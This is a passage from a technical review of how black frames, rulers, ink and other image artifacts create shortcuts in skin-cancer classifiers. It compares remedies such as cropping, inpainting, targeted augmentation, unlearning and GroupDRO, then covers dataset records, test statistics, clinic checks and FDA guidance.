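The simplest remedy is to leave framed images out of the training data, but in the hand count of 4,001 ISIC images, this would remove 26 percent of the malignant images and only 5 percent of the benign ones. When Pewton and colleagues built their training set without dark corners, the remaining images included 1,493 fewer melanomas than other lesions. They added 220 melanoma images from another public collection, Fitzpatrick 17k, and dropped the surplus images of other lesions. About 7 percent of the melanoma images then came from a source that supplied no images of other lesions, which could become a new shortcut.

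Exclusion also does nothing about frames in the clinic, and the network trained on this set reacted strongly to large ones.

Cropping keeps every patient in the dataset but removes some of the visible skin. Cropping to the largest square that fits inside the bright disc discards 36 percent of the disc's area. A round lesion in the centre stays whole only if its diameter is less than 71 percent of the disc's. Large lesions are the most likely to lose part of their border, and an irregular border is one of the signs of melanoma.

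The same crop should apply to every image, with or without a frame. Cropping from the full disc to the largest square that fits inside it makes the lesion look 1.4 times as wide after resizing. If only framed images are cropped, and most of them show malignant lesions, the network can learn to use the magnification instead of the frame.

Cropping by hand avoids some of these losses and worked well against ink in the Heidelberg study. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) object in *Skin Deep Unlearning* that it is slow and expensive, because an experienced dermatologist has to do it to avoid losing important information.

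### Replacing everything outside the lesion

Masking keeps the lesion and replaces the rest of the picture. It requires an outline of the lesion, and artifacts can cause errors in the software that draws it. Masking also leaves any hair, bubbles or rulers that cross the lesion. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced the background with an average one in 2020, the AUC on images from a dermoscopy atlas fell from 0.835 to 0.771. The drop may come from losing useful medical information in the surrounding skin, but part of it could also come from losing shortcuts that the atlas shares with the ISIC archive.

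The choice of filling matters too. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, warn that a flat colour is itself an easy cue to learn, and an early version of their method that used one was not robust to changes of background. The final version has four steps:

1. Use heatmaps from an existing classifier to estimate where the lesion is.
2. Keep that area and paint textured artificial skin around it, in tones from very light to very dark.
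3. Add these copies to the training data for both melanoma and other lesions.
4. Train a new classifier on the originals and the copies.

On 342 test images, the new classifier was 83.6 percent accurate, and one trained only on the originals was 84.8 percent accurate. That difference could easily be due to chance, and both had an AUC of 0.91. Errors caused by a changed background fell almost fourfold. Random backgrounds also helped, so the benefit seems to come from breaking the link between background and diagnosis rather than from the particular skin tones.

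The weak point is the software's outline of the lesion, which on average overlapped with a dermatologist's outline on only 42 percent of the area the two covered together. The software enlarges its masks to protect the lesion, but it also excludes the outer 20 percent of the picture. This helps keep frames out of the mask but cuts off any part of a lesion that extends into that border.

Masking can also help a network that is already trained. In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) used a method they call NoiseCrop, which crops each test image around the lesion, enlarges it and fills the remaining background with coloured noise. On a trap set, where artifacts accompany one diagnosis in training and a different one in testing, NoiseCrop raised an ordinary network's AUC from 0.58 to more than 0.72 without retraining. The network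 had therefore learned useful features of the lesion despite its skewed training data, but the artifacts had more influence on its predictions.

However, the version of their method that included NoiseCrop did worse than the ordinary network on three of four outside collections. The team suspects that the noise removes other weak background cues that networks normally benefit from in those collections. If so, the ordinary network's results there are too optimistic.

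### Inpainting dark corners

Inpainting fills a removed region with pixels computed from its surroundings. Pewton and colleagues tried two standard algorithms. The Navier–Stokes method uses equations from fluid flow to continue lines of equal brightness into the gap. Telea's method works inward from the edge of the gap and gives each missing pixel a weighted average of nearby known pixels. The team inpainted only the test images and scored them with the network trained without dark corners. The table shows the results for Telea's method.

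| Dark corner | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Large | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Inpainting made little difference unless the dark corner was large. For large ones, the network correctly classified about 212 of the 423 non-melanoma lesions, up from about 4, but it also missed more melanomas, 118 instead of about 4. The AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.68, so besides calling fewer lesions malignant, the network got better at telling the two groups apart. The Navier–Stokes method gave a similar AUC of 0.67, with a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.43.

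Nobody knows what skin lay behind a real dark corner, so the accuracy of the filling is hard to check. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration avoided this problem by simulating skin images with and without a frame. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, in *OASIS*, inpainted the simulated frames and compared the result with the frameless version, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 log<sub>10</sub>(largest possible pixel value² ÷ mean squared error)

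A higher value means a closer match. For Telea's method, the value fell from 32.5 for tiny frames to 28.8 for medium ones, so the squared error was about 2.3 times as large. The two algorithms differed by less than half a point at every size, far less than the variation between images. Inpainting therefore has to make up the most image content when dark corners are large, which is also when it most affects the diagnosis.

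If software inpaints only the training images that have frames, the smooth artificial texture it leaves can also become a shortcut. By the hand count, this texture would be five times as common on malignant images as on benign ones, just as the frames were. The painted skin in Nauta and colleagues' experiment may have become a cue in this way. A developer can reduce the risk by also inpainting border regions in frameless images of both classes, at rates that make the texture equally common in each.

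### Adding the artifact to both classes

Targeted data augmentation takes the opposite approach. It adds the artifact at random to training images of every class until its presence says little about the diagnosis. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues describe the method in four steps, which work as follows for black frames:

1. Count how often frames appear with each diagnosis and run an insertion test to confirm that the classifier reacts to them.
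2. Prepare a varied set of artificial frames. The team made six for training and kept five different ones for testing.
3. During training, add a randomly chosen frame to each image with probability *p*, whatever its diagnosis. The team also rotated and rescaled the frames at random.
4. Test the new classifier on ordinary images, then repeat the insertion test with the frames kept for testing.

Keeping the test frames separate matters because a network could learn to ignore six particular frames and still react to a seventh.

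The effect on the training data follows from the artifact ratio. If a share *f* of the images in a class already has a frame, the share after random insertion is

*f*′ = 1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)

The table applies this to the hand count. Its last column shows how much adding a frame would multiply the odds of malignancy if a network learned exactly the association in the data.

| *p* | Malignant with a frame | Benign with a frame | Class ratio | Effect on the odds |
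|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.1% | 5.2% | 5.01 | × 6.4 |
| 0.25 | 44.5% | 28.9% | 1.54 | × 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 63.0% | 52.6% | 1.20 | × 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 81.5% | 76.3% | 1.07 | × 1.4 |

Most of the association disappears at a *p* of 0.25, but some remains at every *p* below 1. Insertion shrinks the frameless share of both classes by the same factor, 1 − *p*, so a missing frame still multiplies the odds of malignancy by 0.78. Adding a frame therefore raises the odds by a factor of almost 1.3 even when *p* is close to 1. At a *p* of exactly 1, every training image has a frame, so the network can't learn anything from its presence or absence.

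Using a different probability for each class removes the association completely. The two probabilities have to satisfy

(1 − *f*<sub>malignant</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>malignant</sub>) = (1 − *f*<sub>benign</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>benign</sub>)

By the hand count, inserting frames in 50 percent of malignant images and 61 percent of benign ones would leave 63 percent of each class with a frame. The inserted frames would then be slightly more common on benign images, which matters only if the network can distinguish them from real ones.

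If a network can distinguish pasted frames from photographed ones, perhaps by their sharp edges, it can learn to ignore the pasted frames and keep using the real ones, which are still about five times as common on malignant images. It can also keep using types of frame that the artificial set leaves out. Six thin frames, for example, would not break an association with large dark corners. Other signs of the equipment, such as colour balance or the faint light patterns that Pewton and colleagues found inside dark corners, also keep whatever association they had with the diagnosis.

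### How well targeted augmentation worked

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues retrained the three networks from their 2025 insertion test, using *p* values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The table shows the *p* value that left the fewest switched predictions for each network, with F1 in percent.

| Network | Best *p* | Switches before | Switches after | F1 without added frame, before and after | F1 with added frame, before and after |
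|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.5 | 1,929 | 50 | 88.2, 88.2 | 51.9, 87.1 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 0.25 | 504 | 187 | 86.6, 83.2 | 73.8, 78.6 |
| Vision transformer | 1 | 5,014 | 87 | 88.9, 90.3 | 32.2, 88.5 |

Switches fell by a factor of about 39 for DenseNet121, 2.7 for EfficientNet-B2 and 57 for the transformer. Choosing the best *p* from the test results makes these figures slightly too favourable. This hardly matters for DenseNet121, because every *p* reduced its switches to between 50 and 82.

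When *p* was 1, the transformer was trained only on framed images, yet it did well on the original test images, most of which had no frame.

EfficientNet-B2 responded much less well. As *p* rose, its F1 on images without an added frame fell steadily:

| *p* | Switches | F1 without added frame | F1 with added frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 504 | 86.6% | 73.8% |
| 0.25 | 187 | 83.2% | 78.6% |
| 0.5 | 310 | 79.1% | 73.2% |
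| 0.75 | 412 | 78.1% | 78.0% |
| 1 | 205 | 73.0% | 72.9% |

At a *p* of 1, retraining lowered the network's F1 both with and without a frame. The drop in F1 caused by a frame shrank to 0.1 points, but only because F1 without a frame had fallen by more than 13 points. The team describes the increase in errors as negligible, which is true of the other two networks in the frame experiment but not of this one.

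Retraining reduced the total number of switched predictions but increased the number that switched from malignant to benign. Before retraining, adding a frame caused about 15 of these switches in DenseNet121, compared with about 30 at its best *p*. For the transformer, the number rose from 0 to about 53. The total fell sharply because false alarms almost disappeared, but a frame could now hide a cancer that the network would otherwise have flagged. These numbers are small in a test of about 7,530 images, but less so relative to the roughly 1,021 malignant images it probably contained.

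Rulers gave mixed results. At a *p* of 0.25, DenseNet121's switches fell from 142 to 77, and its F1 without an added ruler stayed at about 90 percent. The transformer's switches fell from 189 to 34 at a *p* of 1, but its F1 without an added ruler dropped from 88.9 to 78.8 percent and was no higher than 80.3 percent at any other setting. Rulers had originally changed only 2.5 percent of the transformer's predictions, so the loss in F1 outweighed the benefit. In the separate task with faces, the same method reduced the switches caused by glasses by a factor of 1.8 to 3.9 with little effect on F1.

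The team trained separate networks for frames and for rulers, so the experiments don't show whether one network can learn to ignore both. They also measured success only with pasted frames, and a network could pass that test while still reacting to real dark corners.

### Retraining can also make a network miss melanomas

Pewton and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested retrained networks on photographs with real dark corners. They had pasted dark corners onto their training images of melanomas and other lesions, using hard edges for one network and soft, realistic edges for another. They tested both networks on the photographs with and without inpainting. The table shows the results for large dark corners, including those for the original network.

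| Dark corners in training | Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| None | Inpainted (Telea) | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Hard-edged | Unchanged | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Hard-edged | Inpainted (Telea) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Soft-edged | Unchanged | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Soft-edged | Inpainted (Telea) | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

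Training with soft-edged corners raised specificity on unchanged images from 0.01 to 0.80, but sensitivity fell to 0.39, so the network missed about 258 of 423 melanomas. The AUC rose only from 0.58 to 0.63, so most of the change came from the network labeling most images benign instead of labeling nearly all of them melanoma. Hard-edged training combined with inpainting gave the highest AUC, 0.71, which is still poor.

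In a screening program where all 10,000 lesions were photographed with large dark corners and 200 were malignant, the soft-edged network would miss 122 cancers and raise 1,960 false alarms. The original network, given inpainted images, would miss 56 cancers and raise 4,900 false alarms, so a clinic could not use either approach.

Retraining helped more when the dark corners were medium-sized. The soft-edged network had a specificity of 0.53, compared with 0.24 for the original, and an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.64. Sensitivity still fell, from 0.91 to 0.75.

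Pewton and colleagues suggest that the soft transition between skin and darkness gave the network more complex features to learn. Lesion size could also be a reason, because pasting a dark corner doesn't shrink the lesion as zooming out does. The network trained on soft-edged corners may have had few training melanomas that looked as small as those in the test images, and so learned to associate small size with harmless moles. The team trained one network of each kind, so chance could also have contributed.

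Heatmaps were a misleading measure of the repair. After hard-edged training, the heatmaps for images with large dark corners were no longer brightest in the dark region, with an average brightness of 135 inside the lens circle and 111 outside it. This suggested that the network now relied mainly on the skin, but it still flagged 87 percent of the non-melanoma lesions as melanoma.

The two retraining experiments differ too much to compare directly. Pewton and colleagues trained from scratch on about 5,500 images, and their original network had no association with dark corners to unlearn. Their experiment still shows why a developer should test a retrained network on real framed images of both diagnoses, as well as repeating the insertion test.

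### Generated and simulated training images

In 2022, Mikołajczyk and colleagues added images made by generative adversarial networks to their training data. In these systems, one network learns to produce images that another can't distinguish from real ones. Images from a single-class generator, which learned only from malignant images, reduced frame switches from 129 to 59. Images from a two-class generator, which learned from both classes and produced whichever one the team requested, raised them to 223.

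The association between frames and malignancy doesn't explain this difference. Frames appeared on 38 percent of the malignant images from the single-class generator and 37 percent of those from the other generator. Adding either set would raise the class ratio in the training data from 4.4 to about 6, so both networks should have reacted more strongly to frames, but one reacted less. Image quality or chance may have contributed.

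The benefit also did not extend to other artifacts. Rulers changed an average of 81 predictions both before and after the team added single-class images. Dense hair changed 109 predictions before the team added two-class images and 439 afterward. Training only on generated images reduced F1 from 92 percent to 80 percent or less.

Generators can also create new associations. In the samples the team labelled, pen marks appeared on generated benign lesions but never on malignant ones. Adding thousands of malignant images without pen marks would make the marks look like a sign of a benign lesion. Before using generated images, developers should count the artifacts in them and note each one's size and style.

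Simulation gives more control. The OASIS program builds a three-dimensional model of skin and a lesion, places a black ring below a virtual camera and renders the image. The same light falls on the skin and the ring, so the edge of the frame fades more naturally than that of a pasted one. The program can also add rulers, colour charts, hair and blood vessels, and it supplies a matching clean image and a mask for each artifact. Sizikova and colleagues used it to produce 48,642 images with masks, at about two minutes per image.

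They also used the image pairs to train an editing program that adds or removes artifacts in real photographs. It removed frames and hair well but had trouble with rulers and colour charts. Adding simulated images to the training data helped networks outline lesions on darker skin but made no significant difference on lighter skin.

The team did not test diagnosis, because a simulated lesion has no biopsy result. By default, the program adds frames only when the lesion is small, to avoid covering it, so a diagnostic network trained on its images could learn to associate frames with small lesions. Users can change this setting.

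### Unlearning the artifact

Some methods leave the images unchanged and try to keep information about the artifact out of the network's internal features. A shared part of the network extracts these features. One small part, called a head, uses them to predict the diagnosis, and a second head uses them to predict whether the artifact is present.

Learning Not to Learn trains the artifact head to detect the artifact as well as possible. Training normally adjusts the shared part of the network to help each head, but this method reverses the sign of the adjustment from the artifact head. The shared part therefore changes in the direction that makes the artifact harder to detect, while the adjustment from the diagnosis head keeps it useful for the medical task.

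Turning a Blind Eye uses a confusion loss instead. If the artifact head gives probability *q*<sub>k</sub> to each of *n* possible answers, then

confusion loss = −(1 ÷ *n*) Σ ln *q*<sub>k</sub>

For a frame that is either present or absent, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the head gives each answer a probability of 0.5. If it gives 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 1.20. Training alternates between improving the artifact head and changing the shared features so that the head predicts no better than chance.

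In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues applied the debiasing method Learning Not to Learn to seven artifacts at once. A ResNet18 network's AUC rose from 0.447 to 0.514, roughly chance, on their trap sets and from 0.722 to 0.760 on dermoscopic images from the atlas. A deeper network also stayed close to chance on the trap sets, and the team concluded that the debiasing methods of the time were not ready to solve the problem.

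Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suspected that seven artifact heads had interfered with one another, so they tested ink and rulers separately. To create a strong shortcut, they removed benign training images that had the mark and duplicated malignant ones that did. They tested the networks on the 130 lesions from the Heidelberg ink study, with real ink and digitally added rulers. The table gives the average AUC over six training runs.

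| Training method | No ink | Ink | No ruler | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Combination of the two | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Every method recovered some of the lost performance with little effect on unmarked images, but different methods worked best for ink and rulers. The results do not include false alarms. When every image has the mark, AUC can be high despite many false alarms, as it was for ink in the Heidelberg study.

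The same methods can target bias from the imaging device as a whole. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used image dimensions as a stand-in for the device and trained networks to unlearn them. One of the methods, Turning a Blind Eye, raised the AUC on a set of 100 dermoscopic images from 0.853 to 0.908 with one network design but lowered it from 0.877 to 0.809 with another.

Unlearning an artifact also conflicts with learning the diagnosis when the two are correlated. In the hand count, frames are so much more common on malignant images that the correct diagnosis alone could predict the presence of a frame with an AUC of about 0.70. Features that carry no information about frames would therefore have to lose some information about the diagnosis too. Making frames equally common in both classes first, for example through targeted augmentation, removes this conflict.

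### Training for the worst group and learning from a teacher

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a shortcut that fails on a few of them can still look attractive. In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues divided their training images into groups by diagnosis and by the exact combination of seven artifacts. Of the 256 possible groups, more than 90 contained images. They then used a method called GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

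minimise max<sub>g</sub> (average loss in group *g*)

Suppose frames match the diagnosis in 95 percent of images. A network that relies on frames might give the correct diagnosis a score of 0.9 when they match and 0.1 when they don't. Its loss is 0.11 on the matching images and 2.30 on the others, for an average of 0.22. A network that doesn't use frames and gives the correct diagnosis a score of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36 on every image. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it favors the network that relies on frames. GroupDRO minimizes the loss on the worst group, which is 2.30 for the first network and 0.36 for the second, so it favors the second.

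On the strongest trap set, GroupDRO raised the AUC from 0.58 to 0.68, and adding NoiseCrop at test time raised it to 0.74. With less skewed training data, GroupDRO did worse than ordinary training on the team's own test images, as expected if ordinary networks were benefiting from the artifacts.

The gains on outside images depended on which artifacts those images contained. GroupDRO helped on PH2, where dark corners are very common, but not on dermoscopic images from Derm7pt, where dark corners are rare and the rulers have a different style. The networks had apparently learned to ignore the labeled artifacts without becoming better at classifying lesions in general. GroupDRO also needs an artifact label for every training image. The team obtained these labels from automatic classifiers, whose errors put images in the wrong group.

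Distillation requires fewer labels but adds a second network. One network, the student, learns partly by imitating the other, the teacher. If the teacher doesn't use the shortcut, imitating it can reduce the student's reliance on the shortcut, even where using it would lower the student's own loss. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) applies this to the network's intermediate layers as well as its output. This makes sense if, as Boland and colleagues found, noise across the whole image and small local marks affect different layers.

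The study compares a specialist teacher, fine-tuned for the medical task, with a teacher trained only on the everyday photographs in ImageNet. It also tests a teacher-free version that discourages overconfidence in the intermediate layers. An ImageNet teacher can't have learned to associate frames with melanoma, but it has also learned nothing else about melanoma. A specialist teacher can pass on medical knowledge, provided that its own training images are free of the association. The experiments used chest X-rays and ISIC images with artificial noise or small squares as shortcuts, so it is still unknown how well distillation works against black frames.

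### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends mainly on where the artifact lies and whether anyone can imitate it:

1. If one crop removes the artifact from every image without touching a lesion, use that crop in training and in the clinic. This suits thin frames and marks in the corners.
2. If cropping would cut into lesions, add varied artificial versions of the artifact to both classes, at rates that make it equally common in each, and retrain.
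3. If nobody can draw the artifact convincingly, as with differences between scanners, try unlearning or GroupDRO. Both need a label for the artifact or the device on each training image.
4. If the artifact covers part of the lesion, take a new photograph. Inpainting can only guess at the missing part.

Inpainting is a fallback for images that have large frames and can't be retaken, but only if tests on similar images show that it doesn't hide cancers.

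After removing the artifact or retraining the model with it, the developer should compare the old and new versions on real images with and without the artifact, with thresholds set so that both versions have the same sensitivity on each kind of image. The new version is better if its specificity rises on images with the artifact and does not fall on images without it by more than it varies between training runs. A low number of predictions that switch when the artifact is added or removed isn't enough to show improvement, because a network that gave every lesion the same score would never switch.

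## What a dataset should record and what tests a model should pass

To compare a classifier's results on images with and without a black frame, a developer needs a record of which images have one. Dataset makers, developers and clinics each hold part of the information needed for this comparison. US and EU rules so far require little of this information, although regulators have begun to give advice on the subject.

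### What dataset makers should record

| Detail for each image | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Coded patient, clinic and date | Keeping a patient's images together in a split, and counting artifacts within each clinic and period |
| Device model, attachment and camera | Separating differences between devices from differences between patients |
| Zoom, cropping, padding and resizing | Finding out whether a frame came from the lens or from later processing |
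| Diagnosis, and whether a biopsy confirmed it | Comparing biopsied lesions with each other |
| Each artifact, and the share of the picture it covers | Calculating class ratios for small and large artifacts separately |

Dataset makers should publish each artifact's definition and its frequency by diagnosis and site. The summary file that Gómez-Martínez and colleagues supply with DermArtifactDB gives the frequency of each artifact in each collection, the number of artifacts per image and the pairs that occur together. It has no breakdown by diagnosis, so users have to match the artifact labels to the diagnoses themselves.

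A dataset should keep the original image alongside any cleaned version. If only a cropped copy survives, nobody can check whether cropping removed more frames from melanomas than from moles. Originals sometimes contain a patient's name, which the dataset's makers have to cover before publication. They should label the cover too, because it adds a new mark to the image.

Labels that come with a dataset still need checking. EMBED, a collection of 398,458 mammograms, has tags for spot compression, in which a small paddle presses on one part of the breast. *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024) reports that many spot compression images lack the tag. The team labelled 22,012 images by hand and found circular skin markers on 22 percent of them. That figure doesn't apply to EMBED as a whole, because the team chose only the first images at random and then used a model to find more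 that were likely to contain each artifact.

A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's makers answer standard questions about why they collected the data, what it contains, how they processed it and who maintains it. One question is whether they kept the raw data. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues wrote a datasheet for DermArtifactDB and followed the FAIR principles, which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

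*VIDS* (2026), a proposed standard for medical imaging datasets, has 22 checks. A dataset gets full credit for information that software can read and half credit for information that users have to extract, for example from an accompanying paper. Five checks concern the people and tools behind the labels, and three concern the file format, the file names and a metadata file for each image. A dataset could pass all eight without recording how many images with each diagnosis contain artifacts, so a good score doesn't rule out a strong association between artifacts and diagnosis.

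A datasheet describes a dataset at its release, but researchers may discover a shortcut years later. The chest drain labels for the NIH X-rays, for instance, came from separate projects, one of which labelled 3,709 images of collapsed lungs by hand. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues therefore proposed a living review of medical imaging datasets, according to Pedersen and colleagues, which researchers would keep updating with findings such as known shortcuts. A developer could consult it before training, though a dataset with no entry may not have been examined.

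### Splitting by patient and by site

All images of one patient should be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise both sets may contain the same skin photographed with the same device. Pedersen and colleagues split PadChest by patient identifier for this reason. They also found duplicate images, conflicting records of patients' sex and an X-ray of a skull there, so splitting by identifier alone may not keep the two sets separate.

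Pooling public datasets adds to the problem. *Dataset Collections* (2026) searched for images that appear in more than one 3D medical dataset and found widespread reuse. It used perceptual hashing, which computes a short code from an image's appearance so that near-identical images get similar codes. It also released about 526,000 of these codes for comparison and proposed a short metadata profile for recording where images came from. Developers of skin image classifiers could run the same kind of check, but cropping out a frame may change the code enough to hide a match.

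Some test images should come from sites that supplied no training images. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends this in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A second test set, with new patients from the training sites, helps interpret the result. If specificity on images with black frames falls only at the new sites, the network may have learned an association that holds only at the training sites.

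The new sites need both framed and frameless images. Even then, they can share a shortcut with the training sites, as happened with shoulder position in the COVID-19 X-rays.

Test images should also go through the same processing as images in routine use, as FDA recommends. If a developer crops frames out of the test set by hand, the test measures how the model performs when someone crops the images first.

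### Reporting every combination of artifact and diagnosis

A model's sensitivity on a group of images can mislead unless its specificity on the same group is also reported. In the 2019 ISIC challenge, classifiers detected 80 percent of melanomas on palms and soles, compared with 70 percent of melanomas on average. Bissoto considers the higher figure inflated, because lesions on palms and soles were more often melanomas in the training data. A classifier that called every lesion on a sole malignant would detect 100 percent of the melanomas there, and only its specificity would show that it also misclassified every benign lesion.

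For black frames, a developer should therefore report sensitivity on malignant images and specificity on benign images, separately for images with and without a frame. Suppose specificity is 88 percent with a frame and 96 percent without. If 5.2 percent of benign images have a frame, as in the hand count of 4,001 ISIC images, overall specificity is 95.6 percent, or 442 false alarms per 10,000 benign lesions, but a clinic whose device puts a frame on every image would get 1,200.

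The difficulty is collecting enough framed images. For a true rate *p* and *n* independent images, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The table applies this to a test set of 1,000 malignant and 1,000 benign images, using the frame frequencies from the hand count and assuming a true rate of 88 percent in every group.

| Group | Images | Result | Margin (points) |
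|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, frame | 260 | Sensitivity | ±4 |
| Malignant, no frame | 740 | Sensitivity | ±2 |
| Benign, frame | 52 | Specificity | ±9 |
| Benign, no frame | 948 | Specificity | ±2 |

A measured specificity of 88 percent on the 52 framed benign images could thus reflect a true value anywhere from about 79 to 97 percent. To reach a margin of 3 points, the developer needs

*n* = 1.96² × 0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 450

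framed benign images. At a frequency of 5.2 percent, that takes a random sample of about 8,700 benign images.

Sensitivity is easier to measure in a dataset with many cancers, because frames are more common on malignant images. A margin of 3 points requires about 1,730 malignant images. In a screening programme where 2 percent of lesions are malignant, finding that many would require examining about 87,000 lesions.

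These numbers apply when each image comes from a different patient. If each patient supplies *m* framed images and the errors on them have a correlation of *r*, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.1, it rises from 450 to about 590.

A developer can save effort by picking framed images from a large archive instead of waiting for new ones. This doesn't distort the specificity for framed images if they are picked at random. The overall specificity must then weight framed and unframed images by their shares of the clinic's images. The framed images should also come from several clinics, or the results will reflect one clinic's patients as much as the frame.

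For rare diseases, even an archive may have too few cases to test a classifier on each scanner. The PadChest test set has only four cases of collapsed lung from one of its two scanners. If a classifier detected all four, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity would still run from about 40 to 100 percent.

The groups that FDA's draft lists for separate analysis include clinical site, equipment such as camera brand, and other relevant confounding factors. The draft calls for statistically adequate numbers only when the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a group. Otherwise the manufacturer should try to include "reasonable numbers of patients". A submission with 52 framed benign images might meet that standard, so a buyer should ask for the margin of error as well as the percentage.

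### Inserted artifacts as a substitute

Adding a frame to all 1,000 benign images reduces the margin of error for specificity from 9 percentage points to 2 and requires no new patients. This insertion test is therefore the practical choice when real framed images are scarce.

But pasted frames don't reproduce the differences in lesion size and clinic that can accompany real ones, so the developer should compare the results with those on images with real frames. If specificity is 70 percent with pasted frames and 88 percent on 52 images with real ones, the gap is too large to be chance, and either the imitation is poor or the patients differ. With so few real images, the developer could easily miss a gap of 5 points.

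Maron, Schlager and colleagues (2021) built a public test from altered images in *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*. They altered 319 biopsy-confirmed images, 194 of melanomas and 125 of moles, to make two sets. One imitates low-quality pictures, and the other tests whether predictions stay stable under small changes. All four convolutional networks they tested were vulnerable to both kinds of change.

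The team published the images but withheld the diagnoses, so developers must submit their results for assessment, which makes it harder to tune a network to the answers. A similar set with frames, scale bars and ink would let buyers compare products, but it should be larger, since 125 moles give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Developers could count switched predictions themselves, since that doesn't require the diagnoses.

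### Instructions, image checks and repeat tests in the clinic

Clinics can prevent many artifacts when they take the picture. The manufacturer's instructions for a dermatoscope should cover at least these points:

1. Photograph the lesion before drawing on the skin.
2. Clean the lens and press out air bubbles.
3. Centre the lesion and zoom in until the dark corners disappear, as long as the whole lesion and some surrounding skin stay in view.
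4. If the lesion doesn't fit, keep the framed picture for the record. Use the software on it only if the manufacturer has tested frames of that size.
5. Include a scale only if the manufacturer asks for one, and use the style it specifies.
6. Save the original file before any cropping.

An ultrasound operator can save a clean image before placing measurement crosses. X-rays need their side markers for the patient's safety, so radiographers should keep them in a consistent place away from the anatomy the software assesses.

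Software can also check each image before computing a malignancy score. It could measure how much of the image is dark, prompt the user to take a new photograph if too much is, and withhold the score if that one is also too dark. FDA's draft recommends that manufacturers describe such checks in their submissions and explain how they suit the intended patients and setting.

Rejecting images with large dark corners would exclude a larger share of melanomas than of other lesions. In Pewton and Yap's count, these corners appeared in 8.6 percent of melanoma images and 2.1 percent of images of other lesions. A rejected image should therefore lead to a new photograph or a doctor's examination, and should never count as a negative result.

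Test reports should also include the images the software rejects. If it rejects 86 of 1,000 melanomas and detects 90 percent of the rest, it has detected 82 percent of all the melanomas.

A new dermatoscope, camera attachment or software version can change the results, so the clinic should repeat its tests after each one. For a new device, staff can photograph the same lesions with the old and new equipment and count how many predictions change. If none change across 300 independent lesions, the clinic can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of change is below about 1 percent. For a new software version, staff can run it on stored images. The manufacturer shouldn't receive those images for training, or the next test will be too easy.

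Between tests, the clinic can track the share of images with a frame and the share of lesions flagged, separately for each device. A sudden rise in both may mean that someone has changed the zoom.

### US rules and FDA advice

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance gives two examples of how a model can learn a false association from acquisition artifacts: a ruler in clinical images of melanoma, and a single instrument used for all the diseased cases. FDA warns that such an association is particularly hard to find when the test data contain the same confounder as the training data.

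However, FDA uses "should" in its guidance for what it recommends but does not require, and this document was not yet final in autumn 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, which began in October.

The binding rules are more general. The quality system regulation, 21 CFR Part 820, requires manufacturers to manage the risks of changes in performance, and Parts 803 and 806 require them to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. A melanoma missed because of a black frame could fall under the reporting rules, but the clinic would first have to discover that the frame caused the error.

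Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already sold legally. FDA generally doesn't assess compliance with the quality system regulation during that review. It also generally doesn't require a plan for monitoring performance after sale, unless the rules for that type of device include one.

Such rules, called special controls, bind every manufacturer of the device type. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists a recent order on software that analyses images from swallowed capsule cameras. The order's special controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. FDA could require artifact tests for a type of skin classifier in the same way.

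For retraining, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final but nonbinding guidance. A manufacturer can describe planned updates in its original submission and, once FDA has authorised the plan, make the covered changes without a new submission for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that other modifications can still require a new submission. A plan to retrain on images with added frames should include the four results for frames and diagnoses and set a limit on how far any of them may fall, because such retraining can reduce false alarms while causing a network to miss more melanomas.

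Clinical studies have separate reporting guidelines, which are not legally binding. The FDA's draft refers to CONSORT-AI for trial reports, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluation. Under CONSORT-AI, authors should state the software version and explain how they handled poor-quality input, but they can do both without reporting results separately for images with and without black frames.

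### EU law and its dates

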